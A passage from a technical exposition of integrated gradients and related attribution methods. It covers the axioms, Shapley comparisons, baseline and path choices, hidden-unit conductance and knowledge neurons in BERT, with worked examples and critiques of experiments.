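Affine scale invariance means that a change of units does not affect the scores. If a network takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and someone converts both the data and the network to Celsius, the temperature's score must stay the same. A method that satisfies this axiom must use stretched copies of a single path from all zeros to all ones. On that path every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1, so symmetry applies to every pair of interchangeable features and the path has to be straight. The bending path of Lerma and Lucas violates the axiom because its shape depends on the units.

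An example from Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrates the conditions in the next two rows. The function is F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, the baseline is zero, and the output at (5, 1) is 216. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the function depends only on their sum. Integrated gradients satisfies this with scores of 180 and 36, which have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is at least as steep as another's everywhere, its score per unit of displacement from the baseline is at least as high. The two slopes are equal everywhere in this example, so the scores per unit must also be equal, and both are 36.

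For a product of powers and a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides the output among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. With F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101.

Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a characterisation based on proportionality in 2019, but it had the same weakness as the 2017 argument. Lundstrom and colleagues found that its reduction to cost sharing fails for a method that reverses the sign of the change in output, and that requiring non-decreasing positivity fixes the reduction.

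These theorems are sound, but how persuasive they are depends on their conditions. Proportionality is a reasonable condition when the features are dollars invested in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for a network's inputs.

### The Shapley alternative

The main alternative to integrated gradients is Shapley–Shubik, or baseline Shapley, which also comes from cost sharing. It switches features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all orders. It satisfies completeness, linearity, both sensitivity axioms, implementation invariance and symmetry.

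Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 3) as the input. The straight path consists of the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is always the smaller value. The slope is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ all the way along, and integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. For Shapley–Shubik, switching x₁ first leaves the minimum at 0 and x₂ then raises it to 1. In the other order x₁ gets the credit. The average is one half each. (Sundararajan and Najmi list Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5 for the same function at (5, 1), but their own definition gives one half each there too.)

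Both answers are defensible. At (1, 3) only x₁ limits the output, and a small increase in x₂ would do nothing, which supports scores of 1 and 0. But resetting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero, so a score of 0 for x₂ does not mean that the network could do without it. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference "somewhat subjective".

The two methods are more closely related than this example suggests. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature into m small increments and apply the Shapley calculation as if each increment were a separate feature. As m grows, the path made by adding the increments in random order gets closer to the straight line, and for smooth functions the scores approach those of integrated gradients. The methods therefore differ in whether each feature changes from its baseline value all at once or gradually, together with the others.

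The gradual version is more practical for large networks. The pixels in a 10,000-pixel image can be switched in 10,000! different orders, and even a single order takes one run of the network per pixel. Switching pixels one by one also produces mixtures of black and original pixels that may be very unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort the scores, but they reported no measurements.

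Shapley–Shubik has the advantage of satisfying demand monotonicity, which integrated gradients violates. This axiom requires that if a function never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature must not lower its score. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, with x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.9 when x₁ = 0.9, because x₁ is the smaller input throughout the path. When x₁ = 1.1, it is the larger input throughout, and its score drops to 0. The Shapley–Shubik score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues proved more generally that integrated gradients can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input when a network contains ReLUs or maxima, but not when the network's gradient changes smoothly enough.

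Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any attribution method is best for every purpose, and they suggest choosing a method based on which of the less common axioms suits the application. Someone explaining a model of pooled investments might want proportionality, while someone comparing the scores of similar inputs may care more about demand monotonicity.

None of these axioms determines which baseline to use. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give an output of 0, so both fit the advice to start from a neutral prediction. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ with the first baseline but to x₂ with the second, where x₁ is already 1 and doesn't change along the path.

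## The choice of baseline and path

Scores are relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can turn a score of zero into a negative one. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 0), the baseline (0, 0) gives scores of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The baseline (0, 1) gives 1 and −1, because x₂ drops from 1 to 0 and lowers the output by 1. These last two scores sum to 0, as completeness requires, because the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input.

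### Black pixels and neutral outputs

A black baseline gives black pixels a score of exactly zero because they do not differ from it. Even if a classifier recognises pandas by their black patches, the pixels in those patches will score zero.

The choice of baseline can change which inputs get credit for the output. A simple edge detector is F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, where 1 is white and 0 is black. Its output is 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black. With a black baseline, (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the white pixel. With a white baseline, (1, 1), it attributes the whole output to the black pixel, and with a mid-grey baseline it attributes half to each. The detector's output is 0 at all three baselines, so the advice from Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with a near-zero output doesn't determine which one to use.

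For some networks, it is hard to find a baseline that produces a neutral output. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave a completely black image to DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, and it still returned bounding boxes and class scores. They consider it almost impossible to work backwards from a neutral output to an input that produces it, so they keep the black image and use whatever the network returns for it as the reference output. This is consistent, but the reader has to interpret the pixel scores relative to that baseline. If a class score is 0.3 for the black image and 0.9 for the photograph, the pixel scores account for only the 0.6 difference.

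Cui and Fan also want to judge attributions by the error between an attribution and its target. This error can reveal poor approximations, but if the target is the change in output, exact integrated gradients has zero error for every baseline.

### What counts as absence

The common baselines differ in what they treat as missing:

| Baseline | What counts as absence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
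| Zero vector | every number is 0 | 0 may be an ordinary value, or match no real input |
| Black image | no light | black pixels score nothing |
| Blurred copy of the image | no fine detail | areas that were already smooth score almost nothing |
| Padding or mask token | an empty slot in the text | the network may respond to the token itself |
| Training examples | nothing unusual about the feature | common values can score close to nothing |

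Zero can be a misleading default baseline. Many image classifiers subtract the average pixel value before they process a picture, so an all-zero input to the network represents a grey image. In a table of patients, an age of zero means a newborn. In a language model, a zero embedding usually corresponds to no word.

Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length, belong to the vocabulary. But models usually don't attend to them, so a padding token that the model does attend to is an unfamiliar input. Some models also use the same token for padding and another purpose, as Qwen does with its end-of-text token. A mask token suits models trained to fill in blanks, although such a model may predict the missing word from its neighbours, in which case the word's information is still present.

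Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids choosing a single baseline. It draws baselines x′ from the training data and positions α uniformly between 0 and 1, then averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over the draws. This differs from using the average training image as the baseline, because it averages the scores and not the images. The exact scores sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For the edge detector, a dataset that is half black images and half white ones gives each pixel a score of one half.

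The drawback is that a feature's score depends on how common its value is. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which two independent features each take the value 1 or 2 and the model adds them. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90% of the data and x₂ is 2 in 10% of it. At the input (2, 2), Shapley values measured against the average output are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, and expected gradients gives the same scores because the function is a sum. Sundararajan and Najmi regarded this as a failure of symmetry, since the features have the same value and the same role. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because a value farther from its mean does more to explain why the output is unusual. On their reading, a low score can mean that the value is typical, so it doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

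Expected gradients can also be slow. Each draw needs only one gradient, but users need many draws because the average of a few is noisy. A more specific baseline, such as the input before an edit, may be better when the question is about one particular change.

### Points that resemble no real input

The second difficulty is that the path can pass through inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which a classifier can probably handle, but the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure. In a language model with a zero baseline, the path begins with every token's embedding shrunk to a tiny fraction of its length, and the model was not trained on such inputs. Integrated gradients still gives the gradients there the same weight as those near the real text.

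*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients, computed with an all-zero baseline, with the paper's own method, Semantic Scope. Semantic Scope takes the gradient of the predicted word's logit at the actual input and measures its length for each token. In the paper's example, LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model, predicts the word "liberal" for a person's politics. Semantic Scope attributed this prediction mainly to the token "Columbia". Integrated gradients, also measured by the length of each token's vector of scores, gave far more weight to tokens early in the sentence and obscured "Columbia".

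To find out why, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at several points on the path. Around α = 0.01 the gradients were large, and they fell roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever they are. Further along the path, the largest gradients often belonged to function words such as "and". The gradients near the baseline were so large that they dominated the total.

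This comparison, from January 2026, uses only one sentence and one model. "Columbia" is a plausible answer, but the example alone doesn't show that it was the decisive word for the model. Taking lengths also discards the signs of the scores. Liu and colleagues used only 20 points on the path, whereas the tests on larger language models described earlier needed about 500 or more, so some of the distortion could be numerical error.

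A revised version of the paper adds a much larger test, with six models and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The model predicts the last word of a story passage in one dataset and of an English translation from German in the other. Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and combined the resulting drops in the log-probability of the correct word into one number. The table leaves out the minus signs, so a higher number means the method found tokens the model relied on more.

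| Model | Stories: integrated gradients | Stories: Semantic Scope | Translation: integrated gradients | Translation: Semantic Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.64 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.78 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

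Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient in seven of the twelve comparisons, sometimes by a lot, but better in the other five, including all four with Qwen. The paper's statement that the method "performs poorly for LLMs" is too broad for these results. But integrated gradients beat all the other methods only once, on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

The test also has a baseline problem, because removing a token means putting something in its place. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, the pattern of results held for LLaMA and Qwen but not for Gemma. On Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients had been ahead with zeros but tied with Semantic Scope at 0.42 with padding tokens. On Gemma-3 1B, its large deficit shrank to almost nothing.

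### Changing the path

Researchers have proposed many remedies, most of which change the baseline, the path or the weight given to each part of the path. Expected gradients changes the baseline.

Some methods change the path. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually restores the detail, so the intermediate points look like out-of-focus photographs. At each step, Guided IG moves only the features that currently have the smallest gradients, which keeps the path away from regions where gradients are large and possibly noisy. For text, Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients bends the path to pass close to the embeddings of real words, although those words may not form a sensible sentence together.

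Paths through more natural points don't reliably produce better scores. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared several methods on six image classifiers by revealing pixels in order of their scores and tracking how quickly each classifier became confident. Blur IG did better than ordinary integrated gradients on three of the six, and Guided IG did better on two. Myana and colleagues argue that by avoiding large gradients, Guided IG discards useful information along with the noise.

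### Changing the weights

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but draw the baseline from random points on it. Averaging over these baselines turns out to be the same as weighting the gradients. Suppose the draws are uniform. A gradient at position α enters the calculation only if the sampled baseline comes before α, which happens with probability α. The score is therefore

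(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A gradient a tenth of the way from the baseline to the input gets a weight of 0.1, and the gradient at the input gets a weight of 1. This weighting reduces the influence of the strange points near the baseline and takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients.

The scores now sum to F(x) minus the average output along the path, instead of F(x) − F(x′), which partly brings back the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are small, so the score is 0.25, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. The method doesn't help with black pixels either, because the sampled baselines all lie on the path, and a pixel that is black at both ends is black in every baseline.

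Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the gradients contain independent random noise, uniform sampling cuts the variance of the scores to a third. In 1,000 trials on three functions of three variables, with artificial noise added to the gradients, they found ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. They also confirm that weighting the gradients directly converges faster than sampling baselines. But these experiments involve no trained network and measure only the two properties that the paper sets out to improve, so they do not test faithfulness. The drop in variance can also mislead, because the scores shrink too. On a linear function, the weighting halves every score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its former size, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the score.

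Myana and colleagues change how features share the output at each step. Their method, ERIG, measures how much the output changed during the step and divides that change among the features in the proportions

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. The number τ, known as the temperature, controls how even the shares are. A low temperature concentrates them on the features with the steepest gradients, and a high one makes them almost equal. Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3. The shares add up to 1, so the scores still sum to the change in output.

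The formula has no displacement factor, so a black pixel can get a nonzero score even with a black baseline. But a feature the network ignores also gets a nonzero score, because its gradient is 0 and exp(0) is 1. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with an input of (1, 1) and a zero baseline, ERIG at the recommended temperature gives x₁ a score of 0.58 and the unused x₂ 0.42. Squaring the gradients also removes their signs, so a feature that lowers the output can get part of the credit for an increase.

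ERIG has been tested much more broadly than the path-sampled variant. Myana and colleagues report that, on six ImageNet classifiers, it was about 55 times as stable as the next-best method under slight perturbations of the input. It also did far better on two measures of noise that they adapted from photography. Neither result is much evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave every pixel an equal share would also have very little noise, and its scores would barely change under small perturbations. Myana and colleagues also caution that low noise and high stability do not guarantee a faithful explanation.

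The other tests used existing measures. On three standard measures based on the ranking of pixels, ERIG beat the strongest alternative by an average of 0.44%, but it trailed by 0.40% on a second dataset, of cats and dogs. When pixels were revealed in order of score, ERIG clearly beat ordinary integrated gradients, but so did IDGI, an earlier method that uses squared gradients without the softmax. For ResNet101, integrated gradients scored 0.395, IDGI 0.492 and ERIG 0.489. ERIG's scores matched hand-drawn outlines of objects about 28% better than the next-best method's, but that test has the same weakness as the butterfly example. On FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, ERIG led slightly on two measures, by 3.4% and 2.1%, and was within 1.5% of the best method on a third. Overall, the evidence suggests that ERIG is more stable than its competitors and about as faithful as the best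 of them.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Averaging over data raises another problem, because features in real data are usually related. A method's designer has to choose whether the replacement for a removed feature should fit the remaining ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the choice depends on which causal relations are in question. A model's inputs cause its output in the sense that changing an input changes what the program computes. The properties that the inputs record may have different causal relations in the world. For example, a symptom can be an input to a model that predicts a disease, although the disease causes the symptom.

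Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, for data in which both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. The average output is 1/2. The model never uses x₂, but x₂ still gets a nonzero Shapley score at the input (1, 1) if the missing feature is drawn from cases that match the known one. If x₁ is not yet known, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ adds nothing. The score of x₂ is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4.

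The other option is to draw the missing feature from the whole dataset, regardless of the known feature's value. Fixing x₂ at 1 then leaves the expected output at 1/2, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2. Janzing and colleagues defend this option because it corresponds to an intervention, which sets one input and leaves the others alone. Expected gradients also draws its baselines without regard to the input and gives x₂ a score of 0. But the calculation can include combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, which is another case of the off-distribution problem.

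Some users do want to know about the world. Biologists, for example, train networks on gene activity to find out what drives a cell's behaviour. The driver may be a transcription factor, a protein that switches other genes on or off, while the network predicts from one of the genes that this protein controls. Integrated gradients then credits the controlled gene. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) redirects part of that credit to the cause.

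Causal integrated gradients needs a causal graph that specifies which features influence which others. It trains a second model to predict each feature from its direct causes, and uses that model to split the feature's movement along the path into a predicted part and a remainder. The causes get credit for the predicted part, and the feature keeps credit for the remainder. Suppose F(x₁, x₂) = x₂, and the second model predicts x₂ as 0.8 × x₁. From a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Causal integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 0.8 and x₂ a score of 0.2.

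The scores still sum to the change in output, but the method does not satisfy sensitivity(b), the rule that an unused feature must score zero. Michiels and colleagues say that the method describes the data rather than the model and is not suitable for debugging a model's peculiarities. For example, someone checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode could get a high score for the postcode even if the model doesn't use it.

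The method did well at its intended purpose. Michiels and colleagues used artificial data to compare its rankings with the true effects of setting each feature to a new value. For features with no causes of their own, the rankings matched the true effects almost perfectly, and much better than those from ordinary integrated gradients. The test was favourable because the method was given the true causal relations and didn't have to learn them. In a simulation of gene activity, it recovered the known drivers better than the other methods tested.

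The third test used real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system. The true causal graph is unknown for these cells, so Michiels and colleagues took one from a database and checked the results against regulators inferred by separate software. Compared with ordinary integrated gradients, causal integrated gradients gave higher ranks to the regulators that responded to interferon and lower ranks to the genes whose activity changed most. The lower ranks may be what one should expect from a method that moves credit upstream.

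The results depend on the graph. Performance dropped when Michiels and colleagues deleted or reversed some of its arrows, but adding false arrows did little harm. A common cause missing from the graph is a more serious problem, because the method attributes that cause's influence to the features it affects, and a better prediction model cannot correct this.

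## Integrated gradients on hidden units

Implementation invariance means that input scores can't show which internal steps a network takes to compute its function. Suppose two networks each add three numbers, i, j and k. The first has hidden units for i + j and k, and the second has hidden units for i and j + k. For the input (1, 2, 4) and a zero baseline, the inputs score 1, 2 and 4 in both networks. The hidden units score 3 and 4 in the first network, but 1 and 6 in the second.

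*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023), a theoretical paper, makes a similar point about LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. LIME also gives identical explanations for models that behave identically. Its advocates count this as a benefit because the method then works with any model, but learning about the internal steps requires applying the calculation inside the network.

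### Two ways to score a hidden unit

Lundstrom and colleagues split the network at the layer of interest and write F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's activations from the input and G computes the output from those activations. Let h = H(x) be the activations for the input x.

The simpler approach, layer integrated gradients, treats the activations as if they were the input. It needs a baseline h′ for the layer and moves in a straight line from h′ to h:

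LayerIGⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hⱼ dα

This is the original formula with G in place of F, so completeness still holds and the scores sum to G(h) − G(h′).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed the other approach, which they called conductance. It keeps the straight path from the baseline input to the actual input and measures how much of the inputs' attribution flows through each hidden unit:

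Conductanceⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Both derivatives are taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The first is how fast the output changes with the unit, and the second is how fast the unit changes with input i. By the chain rule, their products sum to ∂F/∂xᵢ over all units in the layer, so the layer's conductances sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Input i moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ over the inputs is just the rate at which unit j changes along the path. Writing h(α) for the layer's activations at position α gives

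Conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂G(h(α))/∂hⱼ × h′ⱼ(α) dα

where h′ⱼ(α) is that rate of change. Conductance is therefore a path method on the hidden layer, and its path is whatever route the activations take as the input moves. The new form is also cheaper to compute. At each step, a program multiplies the unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, and it never needs the derivative of every unit with respect to every input. The original calculation scaled so poorly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

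### When the two scores differ

If the layer's baseline is the set of activations that the baseline input produces, both methods start and end at the same points, and both sets of scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). The methods can still give individual units different scores, unless the activations move in a straight line or the units' effects on the output are additive.

For example, a network might have one input x, hidden units h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), and output h₁ × h₂. As x goes from 0 to 2, the activations go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 2. The output's gradient with respect to each hidden unit is the other unit's activation. On the straight line between the two activation points, h₁ averages 1 and h₂ averages 0.5, so layer integrated gradients gives h₁ a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and h₂ a score of 1 × 1 = 1.

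The real activations follow a different path. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₂ stays at 0 and the output does not change, so neither unit receives any credit. As x goes from 1 to 2, both units rise by 1, with h₂ averaging 0.5 and h₁ averaging 1.5. The conductances are therefore 0.5 for h₁ and 1.5 for h₂. h₁ receives less because half of its increase happens before h₂ becomes active.

A unit can also switch on partway along the path and off again before the end. Its displacement is then zero, so its layer score is too, but its conductance may be nonzero. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the activations' path need not be monotone, so the detours that their uniqueness theorem excludes for inputs can occur naturally in hidden layers.

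The choice of method depends partly on which intermediate points seem acceptable. Conductance uses only activations that the network produces for some input, though that input may be unusual, such as a very dim photograph. The straight line can pass through combinations of activations that no input produces, such as (1, 0.5) in the example, but it lets the user choose any baseline for the layer, including one that no input produces.

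That freedom makes the baseline harder to justify. Zero is a reasonable choice for a unit that ends in a ReLU, since it usually means that the unit has not detected its pattern. A token's vector in the middle of a language model has no such natural zero. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) tried several baselines for attributing one layer's token vectors to the previous layer's. One sets every token's vector to that of the token under study, but that token then contributes nothing to itself because it equals its baseline, just as black pixels score zero against a black image. The study tested BERT, an older language model, on 1,700 sentences, and measured whether separate attributions for the two halves of a layer, once combined, matched an attribution for the whole layer. The agreement depended mainly on the baseline for the attention half. However, this test compares attributions only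 with each other, and Suzuki and colleagues did not intervene on the model to test which baseline gave more faithful scores.

### Does conductance find the units that matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, by scoring its filters. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image, and its score is the sum of its units' scores. They compared conductance with three alternatives: the activation itself, the gradient times the activation, and internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path without weighting it by the change in the unit's activation.

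In one test, they took each method's ten highest-scoring filters for an image, switched them off one at a time, and correlated the scores with the resulting drops in the logit. In another, they used each method to choose a few filters and trained small classifiers on those filters alone to distinguish five kinds of object.

| Method | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
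|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation did best in the test that ablated one filter at a time. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because switching off a single filter is much like taking a gradient. Even so, the result favours the simpler method for anyone who wants to predict what switching off a filter will do. The evidence for conductance is stronger when several filters are removed together. Removing an average of 3.7 filters, chosen by conductance, changed the classifier's prediction, whereas removing the top ten by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

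Lundstrom and colleagues found that how well conductance identifies important units depends on the layer. They averaged conductance over the training images for another classifier, ResNet-152, and removed units in order of score by setting them to zero. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring units first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring first did less damage than removing units at random. In the second-to-last layer the order made little difference, perhaps because a classifier with 1,000 labels relies on its units there about equally.

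They also restricted the sum in the conductance formula to the pixels in one part of an image, which gives each unit's contribution to the attribution of that part. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked units by their contribution to the light on the right and removed the top 1%. The classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the pixel scores moved to the light on the left. Removing the top 1% of units ranked by ordinary conductance lowered the confidence to 0.939 and scattered the pixel scores over the image. The units with the highest restricted scores were apparently specific to one of the two lights, although a single photograph is more an illustration than a test.

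### The score as an average of small interventions

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny intervention, and Geiger and colleagues use this to give integrated gradients a causal reading. Let h^α be the point at position α on the straight path, and let h^(α,ε) be the same point with unit j raised by ε. Writing out the derivative as a limit turns the layer formula into

LayerIGⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ lim_{ε→0} [G(h^(α,ε)) − G(h^α)]/ε dα

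The difference in the square brackets is the causal effect of raising unit j by ε with the other units in the layer held fixed. The score is that effect divided by ε, averaged over the path and multiplied by the unit's displacement. In the example with h₁ × h₂, the second unit equals α at position α on the straight path, so raising h₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01α. Dividing by 0.01 gives α, which averages 0.5 over the path, and multiplying by h₁'s displacement of 2 gives the score of 1.

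Unlike a probe's accuracy, a unit's score measures causal effects. It sums the effects of infinitesimal changes to the unit's activation, nearly all of them made at points between the baseline and the real activations. The score is therefore generally not the result of any single experiment on the network in its actual state.

### From completeness to swapping

For a whole representation, the scores do correspond to a single experiment. *Causal Abstraction* derives this from completeness. Let Y be some part of the network's internal state, such as one token's vector at one layer, and write F(x; Y ← y) for the output when the network processes x but the researcher overwrites Y with y. Completeness for Y with baseline y′ is then

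Σⱼ IGⱼ = F(x; Y ← y) − F(x; Y ← y′)

Now make two choices. Let y be the value that x itself produces, so overwriting Y with y changes nothing and the first term is the ordinary output, F(x). Let the baseline y′ be the value that a second input s produces, written Y(s). Then

Σⱼ IGⱼ = F(x) − F(x; Y ← Y(s))

The right-hand side is the drop in output from an interchange intervention, so the summed scores equal the effect of swapping the whole representation. (If Y is an entire layer and nothing bypasses it, the swap simply gives the output for s, so the result is more interesting when Y is only part of a layer.)

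For example, a network might output h₁ × h₂ + k, where Y consists of h₁ and h₂, and k reaches the output by another route. On the first input, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 3 and k = 1, so the output is 7. On the second input, h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 1. Swapping both values into the first computation gives 4 × 1 + 1 = 5, a drop of 2. Along the straight path from (4, 1) to (2, 3), h₂ averages 2 and h₁ averages 3. The score of h₁ is therefore −2 × 2 = −4 and the score of h₂ is 2 × 3 = 6. They sum to 2, which equals the drop.

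The individual scores do not match individual swaps:

| Swapped | Output after the swap | Drop from 7 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 13 | −6 | −4 |
| h₂ only | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| both | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The two units interact, so the effect of swapping one depends on whether the other has been swapped. Swapping h₁ changes the output by 6 when h₂ is 3 but only by 2 when h₂ is 1. The size of h₁'s score, 4, is halfway between these, but completeness alone doesn't require that value because it fixes only the sum of the two units' scores.

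Shrikumar and colleagues measured this gap for conductance in a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units in a layer whose values differed most from their values on a black image, reset them to the black-image values, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 458 for conductance and 457 for a single gradient times the unit's change in value. In the second, the errors were 256 and 255. Integrating along the path did not reduce the error here, but they warn against expecting the same elsewhere, because a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation. The version of DeepLIFT that handles some interactions explicitly did better, with errors of 422 in the first layer and 146 in the second.

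When only the total effect of the swap is needed, making the swap directly is simpler than computing the integral. It takes one run on the second input to record Y and one run on the first input with Y overwritten by the recorded value. The result is exact and needs none of the dozens or hundreds of gradients that the integral requires. *Causal Abstraction* calls the integral an inefficient way to compute these interventions. However, the integral's extra computation also divides the effect among units.

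### Knowledge neurons

The best-known application of integrated gradients to hidden units is a search for where a language model stores facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They suspected that its feed-forward modules, the parts of each layer that process each token separately, work like a memory, in which a unit recognises a pattern and then adds associated information. They scored the hidden units in these modules on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. The output they attributed to the units was the probability of the right answer, the baseline was zero, and the integral was approximated in 20 steps.

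For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the units that scored above a fifth of the highest score. Some of those units might respond to grammar or to particular words, so the team repeated the calculation with differently worded prompts for the same fact and kept only the units that most of the prompts shared. For each relation, such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth, they adjusted the required share of prompts until an average of two to five units per fact remained. The data covered 27,738 facts and 34 relations.

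The procedure found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while pairs with different relations shared almost none. Dai and colleagues then tested how changing the units affected the model's answers. In the first two tests, they compared the results with those for units chosen by activation alone, and in the third, with those for random units.

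| Change to the model | Result measured | Knowledge neurons | Comparison units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | probability of the right answer | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Double the activations | probability of the right answer | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Rewrite the units' output weights | new answer becomes the top prediction | 34.4% of attempts | 0% |

Changing just four of the 36,864 units clearly affects the answers. But the first test is close to the criterion used to select those units, since a high score already means that moving a unit away from zero raised the probability of the right answer. The model also kept about 71% of its original probability for the right answer without them, so the rest of the network must carry much of what it needs. Almost two-thirds of attempts to install a new answer failed.

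It is also unclear whether the units represent the fact itself. All the prompts about Ireland's capital have the same answer, so a unit that only makes "Dublin" more likely would pass the filter just as easily as one that links Dublin to Ireland. Dai and colleagues found that the units were more active on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer (0.485 on average) than on texts that mentioned only the subject (0.019). But they had blanked out the answer in the first group and random words in the second, so the groups differed in the missing word as well as the fact. Their examples are better evidence, though the paper shows them for only three facts. With the city's name missing, the units for Dublin responded strongly to sentences calling it the capital and weakly to one calling it an iconic destination.

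The formula in the paper moves one unit from zero to its actual value while keeping all the others at theirs. Completeness then applies to that unit alone, so its score is exactly the drop in probability from setting it to zero, which a single extra run of the model would measure directly. However, the reported running time suggests that the program did not follow this formula. With 20 steps and 9 prompts, moving each unit separately would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations per fact, yet Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds. Moving all the units in a layer together would take only 2,160 evaluations. If the program did this, it computed layer integrated gradients, and a unit's score includes a share of its interactions with the rest of its layer.

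Dai and colleagues presented the editing results as a proof of concept and noted that they had barely explored interactions between knowledge neurons. Later work has questioned whether single neurons are the right unit of analysis. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that features, meaning patterns of activation that can span many neurons, are a better unit. To compare features with neurons, it uses a 2024 variant of the method that measures each neuron's displacement from a baseline that need not be zero.

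## What a single score leaves out

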